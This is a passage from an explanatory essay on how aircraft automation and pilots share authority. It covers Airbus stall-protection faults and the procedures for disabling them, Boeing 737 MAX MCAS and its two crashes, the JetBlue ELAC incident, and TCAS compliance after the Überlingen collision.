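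Full back stick worked because it commands the maximum angle of attack, which was 5.8 degrees when the descent began. This exceeded the frozen reading of 4.5 degrees, so the computers raised the nose. At a higher Mach number, the maximum might also have fallen below the frozen reading, and the computers would then have lowered the nose even with the stick fully back. Airbus warned airlines a month later that this could happen.

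The third sensor was working, but the computers used only the first two readings and kept the third for comparison. About a minute after the descent began, they detected that unit 3 disagreed with the other two and rejected it. Using the middle of the three values would probably not have prevented the descent either, because two of them were wrong in the same way.

Voting among sensors assumes that they fail independently. Suppose each of three sensors freezes on one flight in 10,000. If they fail independently, at least two will freeze on about three flights in 100 million. But sensors of the same design that fly through the same cold, wet air can easily freeze together, as the airspeed tubes on Air France 447 probably did. The real risk may then be thousands of times higher. Voting is still much better than relying on one sensor, as Boeing's MCAS did.

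The Lufthansa crew held the stick more than halfway back for nearly an hour. They found no suitable procedure in their handbook, so they exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians. The technicians suggested switching off unit 3, which was the only one with a correct angle. This changed nothing, so the crew switched it back on. After looking at the readings, the technicians realised that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen, and suggested switching off unit 2. Since the computers had already rejected unit 3, they now had only one unit left and dropped to alternate law. That disabled the protection, so the crew no longer had to hold the stick back.

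The crew eventually overrode the machine, but it took 55 minutes and help from the ground. It also depended on the aircraft staying controllable in the meantime.

### A procedure for disabling the protection

In December 2014, Airbus gave crews a quicker way to stop flight computers from acting on bad data. In two bulletins, OEB48 for the A320 family and OEB49 for the A330 and A340, it told pilots to switch off two of the three data units, which forces the computers into alternate law. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, made the procedure compulsory the next day.

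Pilots were to act immediately if the nose kept dropping at a safe speed even with the stick held fully back. The bulletins also described early signs of blocked sensors, so that a crew could act before the protection engaged. These signs appeared in a strip on the speed scale that marks the speed at which the protection will engage. On an A330 or A340, pilots were to suspect a blockage if the strip kept rising past a certain reference speed while the aircraft accelerated on a steady path with its wings level, typically during the climb. But the strip also rises for harmless reasons, such as when the pilot pulls the nose up.

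Airlines had reported six improper uses of the procedure and no proper ones when Airbus published *Overspeed event with crew take-over and OEB49 application*, an article for pilots. One crew used the procedure when their aircraft was already in alternate law and had no stall protection to disable. A normal movement of the strip during a turn misled two crews of A320-family aircraft. The other three crews used the procedure just after they had received an overspeed warning, disconnected the autopilot and pulled the nose up sharply.

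One of those three was flying an A340 at 38,000 feet when the tailwind dropped by 41 knots in 14 seconds. The airspeed jumped, and an overspeed warning sounded for nine seconds. The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled back hard. The crew also selected a target speed that was too low, which brought the engines to idle. As the aircraft climbed at up to 5,700 feet a minute, the captain's pull made the strip rise. The crew thought this meant the sensors were blocked, and they switched off two data units about 15 seconds after the captain disconnected the autopilot.

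This removed the stall protection from an aircraft that was climbing steeply and losing speed. It also disconnected the automatic thrust, which left the engines at idle for 32 seconds until someone moved the levers. The aircraft had reached almost 40,000 feet when the first of four stall warnings sounded. The crew carried out a stall recovery and sent a distress call, then switched the units back on and landed safely. In Airbus's simulations, the autopilot would have stayed engaged and kept the aircraft on its path if the captain had left it alone. The crew had made two false overrides, first of the autopilot and then of the protection.

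Training may have contributed. Simulators could not properly reproduce the fault the procedure was meant for, so some airlines trained pilots on a different one, in which blocked airspeed tubes wrongly trigger the high-speed protection. Airbus believes this may have taught pilots to associate overspeed with switching off two units.

The count of six to zero comes from Airbus, which has an interest in showing that pilots should leave its protections on. In the same article, Airbus counts only two wrongful activations of the stall protection in 31 years. It leaves out Qantas 72, perhaps because it was counting only blocked sensors. The count of zero dives against full back stick is still believable, because such a dive would be hard to keep quiet. The count of six crews who needlessly switched off two units may be too low, because a crew that came to no harm had little reason to report it.

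Crews would also be expected to misuse the procedure more often than they use it correctly, because the fault is so rare. Airbus puts the hazard at one case in more than 300 million flight hours for the standard sensor installation. If crews misread the strip only once in every 50 million hours, they would still misuse the procedure about six times for each real emergency. Most overrides would be correct only if crews misread the strip less often than the fault occurs.

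Even so, Airbus was probably right to issue the procedure. A dive that the pilots cannot stop could kill everyone on board, and having a way to stop one may justify a few needless switches to alternate law. It is less clear that the procedure should have included the early-warning signs. At least three of the six crews misread the strip, and would probably have left the units on if Airbus had told them to act only once full back stick had failed. However, that rule would also have made crews start the procedure later in a real dive.

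### The watchdog

Airbus has since developed modifications that make the procedure unnecessary, and regulators have made them compulsory. Airlines fit at least two sensors of a type less prone to blocking at high angles, and install software that can detect several sensors stuck at the same value. The software also includes what Airbus calls an "AoA protection watchdog", which was already standard on the A350 and A380. This independent monitor is active at high speeds and disables the protection if the aircraft's behaviour is inconsistent with activation of the protection.

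The watchdog can catch errors that voting misses because it compares the reported angle of attack with the load factor, rather than comparing the sensors with each other. A fast aircraft near its maximum angle of attack would produce far more lift than level flight requires. If the sensors report such an angle while the load factor stays near 1 g, they are almost certainly wrong, even if all three agree. Airbus says the watchdog would detect a wrongful activation whatever its cause. It may not always do so in time, since the command that caused the first pitch-down on Qantas 72 lasted less than two seconds.

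Airbus thus moved the decision to disable the protection from the crew to a second machine. This suits the problem well because the test involves comparing several measurements within seconds, which a computer does better than a startled pilot, and because the fault is too rare for pilots to gain experience of it. The watchdog could also make a false override by disabling a protection that was working correctly. But it operates only at high speed, so it cannot remove the protection on a slow approach, where a pilot has little height to recover from a stall.

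### JetBlue Flight 1230

Flight computers can also go wrong when no protection is involved. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports, an independent archive of the US investigators' records. The autopilot stayed engaged throughout and corrected the descent after four or five seconds. The crew diverted to Tampa.

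JetBlue traced the fault to one of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, which help move the control surfaces. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes Airbus's warning of 28 November that ELACs with a recent software version, L104, were vulnerable to solar flares. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the structure. EASA and the FAA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, except for short flights without passengers to a repair base. The fix was to return to the previous software version. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, but FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported that Airbus soon had fewer than 100 left to modify.

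The solar explanation is in dispute. *A320 groundings there was no solar flare*, from the industry newsletter Visual Approach, found nothing unusual in radiation data from the day of the incident. A strong radiation storm arrived between 11 and 13 November, before the recall, and caused no known upsets. This is good evidence against a flare, but not against radiation in general, because a single cosmic ray can change a bit in a computer's memory on any day of the year (Daniels, 2026, *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*). The ATSB had considered the same cause for the faulty Qantas unit but did not have enough evidence to decide.

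Others blame a switchover between the two ELACs. Three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, the French company that makes the computers. They allege that JetBlue knew of a recurring fault during switchovers, and their lawyers note that French experts did not list radiation as a likely cause, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. That omission is weak evidence against radiation, because the French notice that mentions a switchover, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, only relays preliminary information from the US authorities. The two explanations are also compatible, since corrupted data in one computer could have caused the switch to the other.

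In its latest published account, the NTSB describes the investigation as ongoing. It reports that Airbus identified "a concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor, and it does not mention radiation. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which renewed the ban on L104 in July, also calls an ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor".

A software update can make a computer more vulnerable to radiation if it weakens the defences against corrupted data. Daniels, an engineer who worked on the A380's landing-gear software, describes two such defences: several channels can perform the same calculation, so that the sound ones outvote a corrupted one, and the software can keep three copies of every critical value. Daniels suspects that the L104 update added a function that the other channels did not cross-check, but admits this is a guess. Thales has said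 it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question, according to a message in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, an online discussion among safety engineers. Another message links to a news report that Airbus designed the update to protect against loss of control in flight.

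## The 737 MAX and MCAS

Until November 2018, most Boeing 737 MAX pilots did not know that their aircraft had software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down. Airbus pilots, by contrast, know that their aircraft has stall protection, even if they cannot always tell when it is acting. In two 737 MAX crashes, false readings from a single angle-of-attack sensor repeatedly activated MCAS. All 189 people on Lion Air Flight 610 died on 29 October 2018, and all 157 on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 died on 10 March 2019.

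Boeing's stated principle gives the pilot final authority, and 737 MAX pilots did have ways to stop MCAS. The crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft the night before it crashed used one of them and landed safely. The crew of Flight 610, the flight that crashed, never found it. The Ethiopian Airlines crew found and used it, but then could not bring the aircraft back into trim.

### What MCAS was for

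The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward. At high angles of attack, the engines make the control column feel lighter than US rules allow. Boeing chose to correct this with software called MCAS (FAA, 2020). When the angle of attack rose too far, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, so the pilot had to pull harder. It worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted.

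KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from the Indonesian investigation of the Lion Air crash, also gives a commercial reason for MCAS. The system made the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

The pilot's column moves the elevators, which are hinged panels on the back of the stabiliser. Pilots also adjust, or trim, the stabiliser so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. If the stabiliser is far enough out of position, the elevators can no longer hold the nose up. MCAS moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees per second.

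### More power, one sensor

Boeing originally limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement per activation. Flight tests showed that MCAS needed more movement at low speed, where control surfaces have less effect, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser can move only 4.2 degrees nose-down from neutral, so two uncorrected activations were enough to use up that range.

Boeing had rated a false activation as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and means roughly that the crew will be busier but will cope. Its simulator tests covered a movement of 0.6 degrees, but not one of 2.5 degrees, repeated activations, or the sensor failure that would cause them. Boeing reviewed the rating after raising the limit and told the FAA's flight-test staff about the change. But it did not update the stabiliser's safety assessment, so the FAA's flight-control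 specialists may not have known.

The rating affected how many sensors MCAS needed. The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, and two flight computers that alternate as the active one. MCAS used only the active computer's sensor. Certification rules allow a "major" failure up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and a single sensor could meet that limit. They allow a "hazardous" failure at most once in 10 million hours, which generally requires comparing two sensors.

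KNKT concluded that Boeing should have treated the failure as hazardous, and estimated that a sensor failed once in a million hours. That estimate rests on a single failure in a young fleet. Boeing's longer record for the 737 includes 25 stall warning activations, mostly caused by angle-of-attack faults, in more than 240 million flight hours, or about one every 10 million hours. The sensor may have been close to the stricter standard. But at that rate, a fleet of 4,000 aircraft each flying 2,500 hours a year would still have about one such fault every year.

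On older 737s, a false angle-of-attack reading could set off the stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. On the MAX, it could also move the stabiliser. Boeing's records from 2001 to 2018 list 26 stick-shaker events on the older aircraft. The crews turned back in 18 cases, diverted in three and flew on to their destination in four. The decision in the remaining case is unknown. A false stick-shaker warning was unpleasant, but pilots could work out that it was false and ignore it.

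### Ways to stop it

On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column automatically cut off any trim that was driving the nose down. This is a good override because a startled pilot will pull back without having to diagnose the problem. But MCAS had to push the nose down while the pilot was pulling back, since that is what a pilot does on the way to a stall. Boeing therefore disabled the column cutoff whenever MCAS was active.

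Pilots could still use the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which stopped MCAS at once and moved the stabiliser back. However, using the switches also reset MCAS, so it started again if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilot let go. Boeing had assumed that pilots would hold the switch until the column no longer felt heavy. If they let go sooner, each cycle could leave the aircraft more nose-down than the last.

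| What the pilot did | Effect on MCAS | What the pilot needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Pulled the column | None, though it raised the nose until the stabiliser had moved too far | That the usual cutoff did not work |
| Used electric trim | Stopped and reversed it, but it could restart after five seconds | To keep trimming until the column felt normal |
| Left the trim alone after one activation | Prevented the next one | That trimming reset MCAS |
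| Extended the flaps | Disabled it | That it worked only with the flaps retracted |
| Used the cutout switches | Cut power to the trim motor | That the trim had failed, and how to trim by hand |

The cutout switches are side by side behind the thrust levers. Pilots learn to use them for a runaway stabiliser, when the trim motor runs without a command. They then have to turn a large wheel next to their seat to move the stabiliser by hand.

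Hardly any airline pilots had heard of MCAS, so two of the five methods in the table were useless to nearly all of them. In March 2016, Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual and the list of differences from the older 737. It argued that MCAS worked in the background, that crews would not expect to encounter it in normal flying, and that they would respond to a fault with procedures they already knew. The FAA agreed, but nobody formally recorded the reasons in the minutes. Boeing also rejected an indicator light for MCAS, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

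Boeing was right that pilots cannot learn every function of every computer, and that a longer manual is not always better. But the few pilots who experienced an MCAS malfunction were the ones who most needed to know about the system. Without knowing what it was called or how it worked, they had to work out from its behaviour what kind of fault they were facing.

### The three-second pilot

Boeing's safety case for MCAS depended on pilots correcting a malfunction. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that they would respond within three seconds, pull the column to hold their flight path, and then use trim to relieve the force on the column. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one because they expected the crew to correct each in turn. Boeing listed the stabilizer trim cutout switches as available but not required.

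Boeing had evidence that a slow response could be dangerous. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and found the result "catastrophic". At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS needs about nine seconds to move the stabiliser by the full 2.5 degrees, so the movement is complete before a pilot who takes ten seconds responds. A single test does not establish how often a delay would be fatal, and the Lion Air captain recovered after taking about ten seconds to trim against the first activation on Flight 610. But the test should have prompted Boeing to find out how long ordinary crews took to respond.

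### The night before

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a nearly new Lion Air MAX. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, probably because a repair shop in Florida had calibrated it wrongly. The installation test should have caught the error, but KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, could not establish that the engineer had performed the test properly.

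The aircraft left for Jakarta that evening with two pilots on duty and an off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat. The captain's stick shaker started at liftoff and continued for the rest of the flight. The captain gave control to the first officer, then compared both pilots' displays with the standby instrument and found that the captain's display was wrong. After the crew retracted the flaps, the off-duty pilot noticed that the aircraft was diving. The first officer said the column was too heavy to hold back.

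The captain saw the trim moving by itself whenever the first officer stopped trimming, decided it was a runaway stabiliser, and used the cutout switches. That took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, during which MCAS activated 12 times. The captain later switched the trim motor's power back on, saw the nose-down trim return almost immediately, and cut it off again. This was a good test of the diagnosis, and the crew could safely try it because the aircraft was under control. They flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand.

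After landing, someone returned the cutout switches to normal. The captain reported the disagreeing speeds and altitudes and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or the use of the switches. The engineers in Jakarta therefore cleaned and tested the wrong parts. An alert reading "AOA DISAGREE" would probably have led them to the sensor. Boeing meant it to be standard on every MAX, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which about 20% of airlines had bought. Boeing had found the error in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and planned to fix it in 2020.

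The crew's override saved their own flight but did nothing for the next one, because nobody passed on what they had learned.

### Lion Air 610

The aircraft took off again at 6:20 the next morning with a different crew. It was using its left computer because it had just been powered up, and the left computer is always used first after power-up. If the airline had kept the power on overnight, the aircraft would probably have used the right computer and its accurate sensor.

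The stick shaker started at lift-off, followed by alerts about speed and altitude. The crew retracted the flaps about two minutes into the flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The captain then asked for the flaps to be extended again, which disabled MCAS for more than two and a half minutes. But nobody on board knew why MCAS had stopped, and the crew retracted the flaps again without recorded discussion.

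MCAS activated 21 times in a little over five minutes. Each time, the captain trimmed back, usually for three to seven seconds, and the aircraft stayed at around 5,000 feet. Each override worked, but the captain could not make it last, so authority over the stabiliser kept returning to the software.

Meanwhile, the first officer spent more than a minute looking for the unreliable airspeed checklist, which the captain had asked for. One of its steps required the aircraft to be stable and in trim, which MCAS prevented. An air traffic controller, who had heard only that the flight had a control problem, gave the crew eight heading changes. The vibrating control column may also have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel turning, one of the main signs of a runaway stabiliser.

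Ten minutes into the flight, the captain asked the first officer to take over, apparently without mentioning the constant trimming. In the next minute, MCAS trimmed the nose down for about 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed it back up for about 13. The first officer was soon pulling on the control column with 93 pounds of force, and later 103. Under the rules, a pilot should not have to apply more than 75, even briefly. By then the aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet per minute, and it hit the sea about 11 minutes after take-off.

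The crews reacted within the three seconds Boeing had assumed. On Flight 610, the captain pulled the column less than two seconds after the first activation, and the captain of the previous flight responded in two to three seconds. But pulling the column no longer stopped the trim on this aircraft. The crews trimmed later, and on the earlier flight the crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to diagnose the problem. Boeing's figure was a reasonable estimate of how quickly a pilot responds to a heavy column, but it is of little use for estimating how quickly a crew can identify an unfamiliar fault amid several alarms.

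The fault also looked different from the one in the checklist. A runaway stabiliser normally moves continuously, but MCAS moved it for a few seconds, stopped when pilots used the trim switches, and started again after a five-second pause. Pilots could easily mistake this for the Speed Trim System, an existing function that also moves the stabiliser by itself, though more slowly. The captain of the Denpasar flight stopped the movement but still attributed it to Speed Trim in a report to the airline.

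### Ethiopian 302

On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add a warning to the flight manual. If the nose-down trim ran by itself, pilots were to override it by following the runaway stabiliser procedure and using the cutout switches. The order did not mention MCAS, but Boeing described the system to airlines a few days later.

Four months later, Flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (2019) found in its preliminary investigation that shortly after take-off the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right showed 15.3. The left stick shaker started. After the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft received four automatic nose-down commands. The pilots countered with electric trim, then moved the cutout switches as the FAA had instructed.

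The switches stopped the next MCAS command from taking effect, but they also cut off the electric trim, the easiest way to undo what MCAS had already done. The pilots tried to trim by hand and reported that it wasn't working. The aircraft was flying fast, with its engines still at high power. Air presses harder on the stabiliser as speed increases, and pulling the column to hold the nose up adds to the load, so the manual trim wheel can become very hard to turn. The electric trim later worked again, so MCAS could act again too. Its final command pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off.

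The order of the two steps therefore mattered. If the pilots had trimmed until the column felt normal before using the switches, they would have had little trimming left to do by hand. The FAA's order mentioned that crews could do this, but only in a note, not as a step. The Lion Air crew flying from Denpasar had avoided this problem, partly because the captain told the first officer to retrim before using the switches.

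A pilot can have a formal override, with a switch and a manual that describes it, but not a usable one. To use it, the pilot has to recognise the fault in time, reach the right control, and still be able to fly the aircraft afterwards. The crew of Flight 610 did not recognise the fault in time, while the crew of Flight 302 reached the switch but could not regain control of the aircraft.

### The dispute over the crews

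KNKT blamed the design but did not excuse the Lion Air pilots. It noted that the first officer could not carry out the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, and that the training records of both pilots mentioned similar weaknesses. The contributing factors it identified, as listed by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, include the pilots' manual handling, use of checklists and communication with each other, along with "the difficulty of the situation".

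The Ethiopian investigators took a narrower view. In their final report of December 2022, they gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS due to a false angle-of-attack reading, and called the system's activation unrecoverable (summarised in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*). The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments because the Ethiopians had left them out of the report. It agreed that MCAS was a cause, but argued that a crew following existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft. A month later, the NTSB (2023) added further objections and repeated that the investigators had paid too little attention to human performance.

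The French agency BEA, which had helped to read the recorders, also criticised the report. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that both agencies said the Ethiopians had ignored or suppressed information from the recorders. The article accepts that mistakes in design and certification created the conditions for the accident, but reports that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance played an even greater role in it.

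These investigators all had an interest in the outcome. Ethiopia's government owns the airline, and the NTSB represented the country that built and certified the aircraft. BEA had less at stake, so its criticism carries more weight. The flight from Denpasar also supports the NTSB's claim that a crew could recover from such a fault, at least if they caught it early. The Ethiopian investigators' term "unrecoverable" is therefore hard to defend for the whole flight, though it may be accurate for the last half-minute.

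However, certifying the MAX required more than showing that some crew could recover. Boeing had assumed that crews would almost always respond correctly. False readings are known to have triggered MCAS on three flights, and two of them crashed. If crews failed only one time in 100, the chance of at least two failures in three flights would be about 3 in 10,000. Even if they failed one time in ten, it would be about 3 in 100. Three flights are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, and two of them involved the same aircraft, but they are enough to reject Boeing's assumption.

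The pilots' part still matters because airlines can act on it. They can train crews to reduce thrust, to trim fully before cutting power to the electric trim, and to describe the state of the aircraft when handing over control. But better training would probably only have reduced the number of crews who failed, and one faulty sensor could still have caused MCAS to push the nose down against the pilots' inputs.

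### New rules for the override

Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and loses its authority altogether if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, because the computers cannot determine which of the two is wrong. Losing MCAS adds little risk, because pilots rarely fly at the angles where it matters, and tests showed that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour is acceptable without it. An Airbus loses more when its computers drop the stall protection.

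The comparison would not catch two sensors that were wrong in the same way, like those on Lufthansa 1829, so Boeing also limited what MCAS can do with a false reading. When the measured angle of attack rises too far, MCAS can activate only once, and not again until the angle has returned to a low value. Using the trim switches no longer resets it, so if the pilot trims against MCAS, the correction lasts.

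Each time the old MCAS activated, it moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position, so successive activations could add up. The new MCAS stops while the pilot still has enough elevator to control the aircraft with the column alone. The pilot can now always counter MCAS by pulling back, although this does not switch it off. This is the most important of the changes for override rights, because a pilot who does not understand what is happening will still pull back.

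The FAA also required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. During the review, engineers found another, extremely unlikely computer fault that would have required a fast response. Boeing added a monitor that compares the two flight computers and automatically shuts down a false trim command. Like Airbus with its watchdog, Boeing used a second machine for a task that pilots could not do reliably in a few seconds.

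Pilots now learn about MCAS in training that includes simulator sessions, which Boeing had designed the aircraft to avoid. Boeing wrote or revised eight emergency procedures and made the AOA DISAGREE alert work on every MAX. The FAA had engineers measure how much force pilots could apply to a mock-up of the trim wheel, and concluded that the manual trim met the rules up to the maximum operating speed.

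None of this stops a single bad sensor from shaking the column for an entire flight. European regulators, who cleared the MAX in January 2021, explicitly let pilots silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker. At least one crew in Boeing's records had already done so on an older 737, about 40 minutes after take-off. A US law of December 2022 goes further, requiring the MAX to have an additional, calculated source for the angle of attack and a way to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. The deadlines run from the date the FAA certifies the 737-10, the longest version of the MAX.

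The shutoff creates a new risk of false override, because a crew could silence a correct warning. The pilots of Air France 447 ignored a correct stall warning even while they could hear it. The additional source should reduce this risk by helping pilots tell which sensor is wrong.

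## Automatic collision avoidance and emergency landing

Airbus stall protection and MCAS can act whenever a sensor indicates a high angle of attack. Other systems have authority only in one kind of emergency, when the pilot has seconds left or may be unconscious. TCAS gives airliner crews instructions for avoiding another aircraft, but it normally leaves the flying to the pilots, who often do not follow them. An automatic system on the F-16 fighter pulls the jet up before it hits the ground, and Garmin's Autoland lands a small aircraft when the pilot cannot.

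### How TCAS works

The US Congress made the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) compulsory on larger airliners after a collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986. TCAS works independently of air traffic control. Each unit sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to calculate how soon each will be at its closest. Above 20,000 feet, it issues a traffic advisory 48 seconds before that point, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a study of the Überlingen collision. The pilots should then look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. The crew should respond within five seconds, without asking the controller first.

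*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how TCAS chooses the manoeuvre. The system projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each after a five-second delay for the pilot's reaction, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical space between the aircraft. It then picks the mildest instruction in that direction that leaves enough space. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

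Because of this coordination, each crew's safety depends on what the other does. Suppose two aircraft are at the same height and will meet 30 seconds after their pilots react. A crew that climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute will move about 750 feet in that time. If both crews follow their advisories, the aircraft will pass about 1,500 feet apart vertically, but if the second crew moves in the same direction as the first at the same rate, they will still be at the same height.

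| What the second crew does | Vertical separation when they pass |
|---|---|
| Follows its advisory | About 1,500 feet |
| Stays level | About 750 feet |
| Does the opposite | About zero |

If one crew ignores its TCAS advisory, it halves the separation, and if it manoeuvres against it, it cancels out the other crew's manoeuvre. TCAS keeps checking and can strengthen or reverse an advisory, but the crews then have less time to respond.

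### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev 154 and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft while also using a second radar screen to deal with a late arrival at another airport. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert and the telephones. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and called Zurich three times but could not get through.

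| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing 757 | Zurich controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory | |
| 43 | | | Tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 38 | The instructor pilot orders a descent | | |
| 36 | TCAS advisory to climb; the copilot objects, and the commander answers that the controller is guiding them down | TCAS advisory to descend; the pilot disconnects the autopilot and descends | |
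| 29 | | | Repeats the instruction |
| 22 | | Advisory to descend faster | |
| 19 | | | Tells the Tupolev that the traffic is on its right, when it is on its left |
| 13 | | The crew reports a TCAS descent | Is busy at the other screen |
| 8 | Advisory to climb faster | | |
| 5 | The copilot again notes the advisory to climb | | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

All 69 people on the Tupolev and both pilots of the 757 died.

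The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed the controller or both had followed the collision avoidance system. They collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the 757 crew followed the system. Each aircraft had lost about 1,100 feet by the time they met, so if the 757 had stayed level, as the controller expected, the Tupolev would have passed well beneath it.

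The rules at the time allowed this. The Tupolev's manual ranked the controller's instructions first and called TCAS an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow it when a controller's instructions conflicted with it. The 757's operator trained its crews to follow the advisory whatever the controller said. The German investigators (BFU), whose report Flight International quoted, wrote that the system's philosophy "provides only one procedure" after an advisory, which is to follow it, but nobody had made sure that every airline knew this.

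Fischer, an air navigation consultant, argued in a letter to the press that nobody should blame the Tupolev crew, because international rules gave the controller precedence. This is partly right, although the BFU found the rules contradictory rather than clearly in the controller's favour. Fischer also asked why the DHL crew kept descending after hearing the controller tell the Tupolev to descend. Levelling off would have saved everyone, but if crews may abandon an advisory whenever they guess that the other crew will disobey theirs, neither crew can rely on the other.

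The BFU also blamed the controller for noticing the conflict too late, and the controller's employer for tolerating one-person night shifts. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, argued that the investigators should have looked harder at how the employer planned the maintenance that had taken away the controllers' usual safeguards.

Much the same thing had happened over Japan 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a controller in Tokyo confused two flight numbers and gave a climbing Japan Air Lines 747 an instruction to descend that was meant for a DC-10. TCAS then instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's crew kept following the controller, so both aircraft descended. The pilots could see each other's aircraft, and the 747 dived beneath the DC-10 at the last moment. Nine people on board the 747 were seriously hurt. Japan's investigators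 wrote to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, urging it to stress compliance with TCAS advisories, but they did not send the letter until a few weeks after Überlingen.

### The machine above the controller

ICAO adopted stronger rules on 13 March 2003, effective 27 November that year. Crews must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre against it. IATA, the airlines' trade association, repeats the rule in its guidance. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss aviation office FOCA, says pilots must comply immediately.

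There were good reasons to choose the machine over the controller. When two aircraft are about to collide, the controller's separation has usually failed, and the controller may have caused the error, as in Tokyo, though some advisories appear even when the aircraft are correctly separated. The two TCAS units also exchange data about the advisories they issue, whereas the Zurich controller had no display of them. And a crew that stops to discuss the conflict uses up the time it needs to escape.

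ICAO's change took authority from the controller, but pilots still carry out the manoeuvre, and US crews may refuse an advisory if they believe it would endanger the flight.

Engineers also updated the TCAS software with a 2008 version that can reverse its advisories in more situations where two aircraft are climbing or descending together. The new version replaced the advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", because pilots sometimes responded to the old wording by moving the wrong way.

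### How often pilots comply

Michalski and Drozdowski work for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (2022), they used a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace to examine 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. By the standard method, pilots had complied with 38% of the advisories after eight seconds, and with 55% of those that lasted 12 seconds.

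The standard method is somewhat unfair to pilots, because an aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute needs about 11 seconds to reach the required descent even if its pilot reacts and manoeuvres exactly as ICAO assumes. The researchers therefore tried a second method that allowed for reaction time and the aircraft's initial movement. It gave 55% compliance after eight seconds and 54% after 12. In another 31% of cases at eight seconds, the pilots manoeuvred in the right direction but too weakly, so most pilots were at least trying to comply.

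Compliance was worst for advisories to climb or descend, never exceeding 33% by either method. Doing the opposite is the most dangerous response, and if the second method's figure is right, pilots still did so in about 5% of these cases two decades after the Überlingen collision.

Boeing had assumed that 737 MAX pilots could diagnose a fault within seconds. A TCAS advisory tells pilots what to do, so they don't need to diagnose anything, yet many still respond poorly. The radar data could not show why, but two reasons seem likely.

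One is lack of practice. *What's going on up there?*, an earlier article by the same researchers (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), put the frequency at one advisory per 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive about one every nine years. Airline pilots did better than military, cargo and business crews.

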